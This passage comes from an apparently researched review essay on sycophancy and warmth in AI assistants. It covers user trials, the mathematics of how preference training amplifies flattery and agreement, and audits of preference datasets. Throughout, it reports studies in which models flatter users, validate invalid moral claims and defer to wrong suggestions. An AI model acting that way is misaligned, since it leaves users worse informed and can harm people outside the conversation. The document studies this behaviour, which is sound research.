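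"Harm" is too strong a word for what the study measured. The main classification used only whether each person's liking and wanting went up or down, so a small change counted as much as a large one. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. The result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) would only just reach the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test, although the result for warmth and personal conversations together was much stronger (p = 0.002).

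Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing are a better guide to whether people ended up worse off. After a month, the warm and cold groups showed no detectable difference in emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, so a large average effect is unlikely.

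People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but no worse than people who had talked to a model just once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took up time people could have spent in more beneficial ways, rather than harming them. The comparison with people who talked to a model once is weaker than the others, because the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials.

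On the trial's evidence, "exploitation" is too strong a word for what the warm versions did to the average participant in a month. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick loses its own brood, whereas the people who talked to the warm versions spent some time and became more attached to a model that did not measurably improve their wellbeing. They may have given up something better, but the researchers were paying them to talk, so the trial can't show what they would otherwise have done.

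It is also unclear which cue people in the trial were responding to, because turning up the vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants encountered.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from agreement. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns.

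The table gives the difference that the approving reply made, compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

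Participants rated the quality of the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the model. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view.

A warm tone didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't clearly raise their ratings of quality. The harm came from what the reply endorsed, and a cold reply could do as much harm as a friendly one. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial did find warmth engaging, so its appeal may depend on having a conversation, or it may affect enjoyment more than judgments of quality.

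The labels also bear on the old claim about social actors. When people believed that an AI had written a reply, they trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced them just as much. So a user can know that she is talking to a machine, and think less of its replies for that reason, and still be influenced just as much by its agreement.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite, rather than from approval making them less so. A later experiment with 1,099 people lends this some support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that a single conversation with a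 sycophantic model didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral model did. But they didn't measure willingness to apologise, so both findings could be right.

Whether participants lost anything depends on whether they were in the wrong. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's users had judged that they were, and someone who refuses to apologise in such a case may lose a friend. No outsider had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. If someone should have apologised and didn't, much of the loss falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the assistant. The cuckoo comparison leaves out this third party because it includes only a parasite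 and a host.

### Does agreement spoil human company?

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer and studied how sycophancy affects their other relationships. In five studies with 3,075 participants, they gave GPT-4o different instructions. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and in some studies a challenging version argued back. The instructions on tone were the same for every version, so the differences come from agreement, not friendliness.

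When 228 participants described a personal problem, they valued practical advice equally from an AI system and from someone close to them, but wanted care and validation much more from the person. Yet in a study of 391 people, the sycophantic version scored well above the neutral version for emotional support and boosting self-esteem, but no better for practical information.

In the next study, which had 592 participants, those who talked to the sycophantic version expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and they felt less need to talk the problem through again. Both effects were small. For expected effort, Cohen's d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, was 0.18. At that size, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared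 with 50% if there were no effect.

The longest study assigned 1,364 people, matched to the US census, to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those given an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about questionable things someone had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version still slightly preferred friends and family over the AI for advice, but less than the neutral group did. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

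People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points because people felt more understood by the AI. They didn't feel less understood by others or spend less time with them. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This analysis can't prove that the narrower gap caused the drop, because the researchers randomly assigned which model people used but not how understood they felt.

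The appeal of agreement also seems to last longer than the appeal of warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood over the weeks, and this feeling declined faster with warmer versions of the model. People in this study felt more understood over time, especially with the sycophantic version. The studies used different models and topics, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, a longer trial period would reveal the problems with excessive warmth better than those with excessive agreement.

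Here the participants did enjoy other people's company less, and the comparison with a neutral model rules out criticism as the cause. But the loss was small, at 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had also planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating before anyone can rely on it much. Nobody knows whether the loss would grow over a year or level off.

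In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest another harm, that people who get used to giving orders to a compliant machine may bring the habit to their dealings with other people. Their clearest evidence comes from experiments in which 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding, and afterwards judged a stranger's work more harshly (d = 0.24). The experiments didn't vary how sycophantic the model was, so the suggestion that sycophancy makes the habit worse is still a hypothesis.

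### The case for warmth

In some experiments, people felt better after a machine treated them kindly. Johnson and Gardner describe one from 1999 in which frustrated computer users felt less bad after the computer gave them sincere, non-judgmental feedback. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better after talking to the warm versions than the cold ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, although the benefit shrank over the month. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

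Gu and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for depression and anxiety. After two weeks, its users' depression symptoms had fallen more than those of people who received only information. The trial is good evidence that a conversational program can help, but weaker evidence that warmth helps, because Woebot's users were also getting the therapy.

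Users of general-purpose chatbots also report benefits. *Technological folie à deux* lists greater happiness, advice without judgment and fewer suicidal thoughts, but it also cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Heavy use may cause loneliness, but lonely people may also use chatbots more.

People can also say why they want an agreeable assistant. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people talked briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they were not simply mistaking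 flattery for good advice. Someone who wants half an hour of sympathy and gets it has received what she came for, unlike a warbler that gains nothing from raising a cuckoo.

That defence works best when only the user's feelings are at stake. It is weaker when she is deciding whether to apologise or leave a job, because agreement can then feel like support while leaving her worse informed. The three-week study also found none of the wider benefits that usually come from feeling understood by another person. Users of the sycophantic version became no more intellectually humble (ready to accept that they might be wrong) and felt no better understood by the people around them.

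Averages may hide larger losses among vulnerable people. *Technological folie à deux* points out that someone with psychosis may form firm beliefs on little evidence, and that a chatbot's agreement could strengthen a delusion. Someone with social anxiety may come to prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so miss the practice with people that would help them recover. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophancy affected participants with weaker social ties more and found that it didn't. But a sample matched to the general population is likely to include few people with psychosis, so a harm confined to them could easily go unnoticed.

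## How could selection on approval increase social cues?

In the experiments, people preferred a moderately warm model to a cold one and an approving reply to a critical one. Training on such preferences will increase warmth or agreement only if it makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived mathematically when this happens for agreement with a user's false beliefs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) The same algebra applies to praise, warmth or any other measurable feature of an answer.

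### How training changes the mix of answers

Preference training has two aims that pull against each other: to raise the average score of the model's answers, and to keep those answers close to the base policy. The usual measure of distance from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the trained model's answers. Training looks for the mix of answers that maximises

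average reward − (KL divergence from the base policy) ÷ β

The number β (beta) sets the optimization pressure. When β is large, the penalty for leaving the base policy is small, and high scores matter more.

At the best mix, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The reward minus (1/β) × log(new probability ÷ base probability) must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the reweighting formula:

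new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its reward.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are effusive, and that the reward model scores them 0.5 and the plain ones 0. If the selection pressure β is 2, each effusive answer has a weight of exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, and each plain answer has a weight of 1. The weighted totals are 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for effusive answers and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for plain ones, so effusive answers make up about 40% of the output. If β rises to 6 while the raters' taste and the reward model stay the same, the weight rises to about 20 and effusive answers make up about 83%.

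### When does a trait spread?

Let *g* be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the average of *g* = Cov(*g*, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. The new average of *g* is the base policy's average of *g* × weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average leaves Cov divided by Z, so a trait spreads exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive.

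For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two groups. If *p* is the share of base answers with the trait, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it, then

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ Z

In the example at β = 2, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 ÷ 1.34, or about 20 percentage points. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when all the answers have the trait or none do. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost always gives the same answer to a factual question, whatever the user suggests, training has almost no agreement to amplify.

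Under weak pressure, the trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.15, and at a pressure of β = 1 it rises to 58% of answers. At β = 2, the few excellent corrections outweigh it, and agreement falls to 26%. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case of this kind to show that the direction of change can reverse as pressure grows. Similarly, a rare kind of flattery that scores extremely well could become dominant even if flattery usually scores badly.

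### Selection moves toward the peak of approval

The effusive answers spread because they scored higher, but stronger cues don't always score higher. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth. Suppose 70% of a model's answers contain no social cue and get a reward of 0, 25% contain a moderate cue and get a reward of 1, and 5% contain a strong cue and get a reward of 0.3.

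| Cue | Reward | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 1 | 25% | 70% | 99% |
| Strong | 0.3 | 5% | 3% | 0.3% |

Moderate cues come to dominate, and strong cues eventually become rarer, even though they score higher than no cue. For a tiny increase in β, each answer's share changes in proportion to its current share × (its reward − the current average reward), a rule biologists call the replicator equation. The average reward starts at 0.265, so strong cues, at 0.3, gain slightly at first. As moderate cues spread, the average passes 0.3 and strong cues decline.

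Selection on approval therefore moves answers toward whatever scores best, which may not be the strongest cue. If strong cues had scored 1.5 instead, they would have reached 28% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 6. An assistant could become more flattering under either set of scores, but it would become effusive only under the second.

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, follows a similar rule. Let *U* be the fraction of base answers that score no higher than a given answer. The model keeps that answer only if the other N − 1 score no higher, which has probability *U* multiplied by itself N − 1 times, or *U*^(N−1). Since any of the N draws could be the winner, the answer's weight is N × *U*^(N−1), and

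change in the average of *g* = N × Cov(*g*, *U*^(N−1))

This weight depends on an answer's rank, not on how far its score exceeds the others. If every effusive answer scored even slightly above every plain one, the model would return an effusive answer whenever it wrote at least one. If 20% of its answers were effusive before selection, that would happen 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with sixteen. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, so the scores of effusive and plain answers overlap and the rise would be slower.

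### From people's choices to scores

A lead in score has to come from somewhere, and in preference training it comes from people's choices. Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of choosing the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−difference))

The difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds. A lead of 0.5 means that people choose the effusive answer about 62% of the time. If they choose praise 55% of the time, as in the poem example, its lead is only 0.2. Praise that starts at 20% of answers would still reach 27% at β = 2, 45% at β = 6 and 93% at β = 20. With enough pressure, training turns the raters' 55 to 45 split into a much stronger tendency to praise. These values of β are illustrative, though Shapira and colleagues' calculations cover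 values from 1 to 100.

Testing whether agreement scores higher than correction requires mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, then average these across all mixed pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement has the higher average score exactly when this average is positive.

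Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its log-odds average about −0.09, because the tenth answer lowers the average more than the other nine raise it. Very weak pressure would then slightly reduce agreement. But if agreement started at half of all answers, it would still rise to about two-thirds at β = 2, because training would nearly eliminate the very bad agreeing answers and make the others more common. Training with a reward model that scores agreeing answers lower on average can therefore still make them more common.

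People's choices may also fail to fit the formula. Raters' preference for agreement then has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward model's errors on mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it can feel supportive, or because they share the user's mistake, in which case the preference should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions.

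### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can but aren't sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct them. With all three reward models, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

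The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. This is consistent with raters preferring accuracy to agreement, at least when a question has a known answer. Training could still make a model more sycophantic overall, because a few prompts where the reward strongly favours agreement and the base model was undecided between the two answers can outweigh many where the reward slightly favours correction.

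To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by whether it favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a separate model. As N grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. The design partly guaranteed this result, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. But the test does show that a gap measured on answers written under instruction also predicts how selection affects answers that another model writes without those instructions. That other model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

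The two sets of instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content. An answer written to support the user may sound more encouraging or confident, and a reward model might score that tone higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that companies often use much larger reward models than those in the study. Some of the "mistakes" were also doubtful. For example, one prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The study measured only agreement, so it doesn't establish that there is a gap for warmth or praise, and the mathematics covers only what would follow if there were one.

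### The same equation in biology

The covariance theorem closely resembles an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a trait, such as how fast a chick calls, and *w* is relative fitness, the factor by which a parent's share of the population grows in the next generation. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term, which includes every change due to offspring differing from their parents.

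For preference training, let each possible answer be a member of the population and set *w* = exp(β × reward) ÷ Z. The selection term is then exactly Shapira and colleagues' theorem. The transmission term is zero for any trait identifiable from the text alone because, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) put it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a sycophantic response stays sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it. "Selection" therefore literally describes what the reweighting formula does.

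Price's equation fits almost anything, so the match is less impressive than it looks. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and most common learning algorithms from it. The equation is true by the definitions of its terms, so it predicts nothing on its own. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection. The predictions about flattery come from the added assumption that an answer's weight depends on its reward as the formula describes.

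Real training follows that formula, the replicator equation, only approximately. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls it an idealised simplification. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows one consequence in a simulation with three possible actions. Under the equation, two behaviours with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other. In the simulation, the more common one gets larger updates because the model tries it more often, so its lead grows. If the two start level, chance in the first few samples can decide which one takes over. If the same happens in language models, which the simulation can't establish, two companies with identical raters could end up with assistants that flatter in different ways.

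### Traits that spread without winning approval

A covariance doesn't show why a trait and a high score go together. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases in which training changes a trait that the reward doesn't target. They compare this with an experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Compliments could hitchhike in the same way if the base policy tended to include them in its clearest explanations.

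In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often it was right. They then tested the model with wrong suggestions. Two of the three models trained with suggestions that were right 75% of the time followed almost every wrong one, as did two of three at 90% and one of three at 50%. When the suggestions in training were right 25% of the time or less, the final models ignored them. This is probably because a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains from copying only if the suggestions are right more often than a random guess among the four options, which is right 25% of the time.

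Some of the models learned to defer to the user even though no human approval was involved and the reward was correct on every question. Exploitation, as defined for the cuckoo, requires that a cue spread because it wins approval, so a rise in sycophancy during training isn't enough to establish it. Researchers would also have to show that the reward model scores an answer higher when only the cue changes.

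### Where training differs from natural selection

Developers can change what the reward favours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company had people judge answers from the latest versions of its model every two weeks. Raters scored nine qualities, including a tone that was not "sycophantic or condescending". When the model began asking needless follow-up questions, the company added penalties to the reward, and the questions became less common. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs.

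Users and assistants don't evolve in step as hosts and parasites do, because a training run takes weeks and human evolution takes many generations. But people can learn, and raters' priorities can shift as answers improve. Reflection AI found that its raters' overall judgments depended most on coverage when the model was weak, and more on focus as it got better. Such changes affect training only if the company collects new judgments. A reward model trained on old comparisons keeps giving the same scores, even if its raters have since tired of praise.

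A cuckoo chick benefits from its call, but the reweighting formula has no term for a benefit to the assistant. The restraints also differ, because a compliment adds only a few words and has none of the dangers of begging. In the formula, only the scores and the penalty for moving away from the base policy limit flattery.

Mutation supplies birds with new variants, but the reweighting formula only changes the probabilities of answers that a model can already give. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its weight. Similarly, in Soubki and colleagues' simulations, a trait could not increase if no answer showed it. Reflection AI ran into this limit when it wanted its model to admit ignorance more often. The model rarely did so, so the company first trained it on example answers, about two-thirds of them refusals to guess, and then used reinforcement learning to reward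 the behaviour. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in pretraining.

This limit gives little protection against social cues, because after pretraining hardly any form of flattery has a probability of exactly zero. If one answer in a million used some cue and scored 1 higher than the rest, the formula would bring that cue to half of all answers at a β of about 14. Rarity can still matter in real training, which uses only sampled answers, often just a handful per prompt, and these might never include the cue.

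In practice, training can also make a behaviour common in places where the base policy seldom showed it. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. After Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that sometimes required it to ask the user for missing information, the habit spread to ordinary conversations, where the model asked needless follow-up questions. A warm manner that raters reward when a user is grieving could similarly spread to conversations about tax returns, even if no rater preferred it there.

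## Do human preference judgments reward flattery and warmth?

Training an assistant on human approval can make it more flattering only if raters prefer flattering answers. Several research teams have audited preference datasets, which record raters' choices, to find out what the preferred answers have in common.

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic built by asking crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which works like the Bradley–Terry formula except that the difference in score is the sum of the features' contributions. Each contribution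 estimates how much a feature helps when the others stay the same.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The effects were small, with no feature changing that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. Among the warmer features, empathy ranked near the top, while friendliness and politeness ranked in the lower half.

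An answer that matches the user's beliefs may be correct, so this result doesn't show that the crowdworkers liked sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake and a helpful one that corrected it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were judging someone else's mistake and could not look anything up, so some probably chose the false answer because it convinced them, not because they wanted to be flattered.

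### Protecting the user's self-image

Audits can also cover questions without a known answer by looking for social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, or "face". In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues take the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman and distinguish two ways of protecting it. An assistant can affirm the user, for instance by telling them they are right to feel as they do, or it can avoid challenging them, by hedging its advice or accepting a doubtful premise. It can also side with whoever is asking, and so tell both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

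Cheng and colleagues looked for three of these behaviours in four preference datasets. They pooled 1,445 requests for advice from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and took 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or view | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
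| Gives indirect advice | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but none exceeded six points. They may also reflect other qualities of the answers, because the comparison did not control for length or accuracy. The pooled figures also include judgments by an AI model, which made the comparisons in UltraFeedback.

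The same researchers found that 11 language models validated the user 72% of the time on average when responding to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 22% for human replies. A five-point difference in the preference data could explain this 50-point gap only if training greatly amplified that difference or if other stages of training contributed.

### When agreement is deserved

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

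Besides HH-RLHF, the audit covered Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers at a time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

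| Dataset | Gap | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Tie | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and they shrink the gap without reflecting what people prefer. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Two other AI graders also found positive gaps in all three.

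Much of this preference was for agreement that users deserved. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets diverged when agreement was harder to justify:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
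| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Chatbot Arena's voters therefore favoured agreement most strongly when a user had made an invalid moral claim. The −2.3% for Community Alignment may be due to chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and a slice of about that size would have a margin of error of roughly ±14 points if half its comparisons were ties. The 23.4% is too large to dismiss as chance.

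A stricter measure counted only answers that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. On that measure the gap fell to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also avoided the opposite error, in which an answer challenges a correct claim. Few pairs in Chatbot Arena had only one answer with that error, but voters rejected that answer about 74% of the time. Those votes were reasonable, but a model trained on them could learn to avoid contradicting users even when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry that datasets full of valid claims may teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

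### The rater's role

Chatbot Arena voters rewarded agreement with a bad moral claim, while annotators elsewhere did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this is because the groups understood their tasks differently. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they personally like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, so its annotators may have thought harder about what an assistant ought to say.

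Shapira and colleagues expected the preference for agreement to be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. But *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, so that can't be the whole explanation. The answers also differed. Community Alignment's came from a single model, which the dataset's creators had told to express diverse values, while Chatbot Arena usually pairs two different models, and the more agreeable one may also be more capable. Having people in different roles rate the same pairs of answers would separate these explanations, but the audit compared only existing datasets.

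Raters who give little reward for agreement may still like being soothed. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that sorts the differences between answers into describable features, and measured how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. Community Alignment's annotators, who barely rewarded agreement, were 12 points more likely to choose an answer that was optimistic and left out criticism. On Reddit, offering encouragement and anecdotes in place of practical guidance raised an answer's chances by 10 points. But Reddit's users also favoured answers that took a critical stance, which Community Alignment's annotators disliked.

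### Praise and enthusiasm

In the most direct test of effusive praise, people showed no clear preference for it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, started with 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an ordinary answer to each question so that it agreed with and flattered the user, then rewrote the result back into a plain version. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each pair, they differed mainly in the flattery. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time.

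With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the test could not have detected a preference of 55%. The flattery was also crude. In the researchers' example, an answer about exercise calls the user's question "insightful" and praises how "perfectly" exercise suits good health. More tactful praise might do better, and so might praise for the judges' own writing.

AI judges chose the flattering response much more often than people did. Three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattery at a rate closer to the human one, although they strongly overvalued vagueness and jargon. A company that replaces its human raters with an AI judge could therefore select for a kind of flattery that people do not reward.

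The evidence is stronger that people prefer an enthusiastic tone, at least among visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort the site's answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Voters may care more about whether an answer is expressive than whether it is kind.

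Positive tone still had a strong effect in a regression that controlled for the number of emojis. But the votes are observational data, and Arena warns that cheerful answers may be better in other ways. Movva and colleagues found that an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, improved an answer's chances on Chatbot Arena but hurt them in PRISM more than any other feature in the comparison. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries and often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.

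### A preference for less human-like answers

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that, across five preference datasets, the preferred answers were on average less human-sounding, less warm and more socially distant than the rejected ones. This suggests that people do not reward every sign of a human companion. To measure how human an answer sounds, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable the text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". "Hello!" scores high on this measure and computer code scores low.

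The difference was largest in PRISM, at 4%. Greetings were the only conversations there in which the preferred answers sounded more human, and that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the preference depended on a rater's age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

Part of the effect may come from the quality of the models. In one of the published examples, the rejected answer only offers to help, while the preferred one explains how to do the task. In another, a weak model says it is 30 years old. The measure also covers only the first 300 characters, where pleasantries tend to appear. To test tone more directly, the researchers trained a Llama model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original's. People preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could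 be due to chance.

The judges' comments explain why the result was so even. Some liked the original because it was "friendly" and "engaging". Others found the new version more concise, or objected to an AI that apologises when it can't feel sorry. Crowdworkers in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) also spread their answers across all five options when asked whether they preferred more human-like text.

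One of the datasets in *HumT DumT* came from Chatbot Arena, the same website whose voters favoured a very positive tone. The two analyses covered different models and used different measures, so their findings may conflict. Both findings could also hold, because an answer can be enthusiastic about the user's question without claiming to be a person, and voters may like the enthusiasm but dislike the pretence. If so, selecting for approval would favour praise and cheerfulness over professed feelings.

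### How a small preference can matter

The evidence is strongest for agreement, which raters favoured in separate audits, though only slightly and not everywhere. The preference for enthusiasm looks larger, but the evidence for it comes from uncontrolled votes on one website. The controlled test of effusive praise is too small to rule out a modest preference, and most of the evidence points against a preference for human-like language. Other features of an answer have stronger effects than any of these. On Chatbot Arena, for example, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, according to Movva and colleagues.

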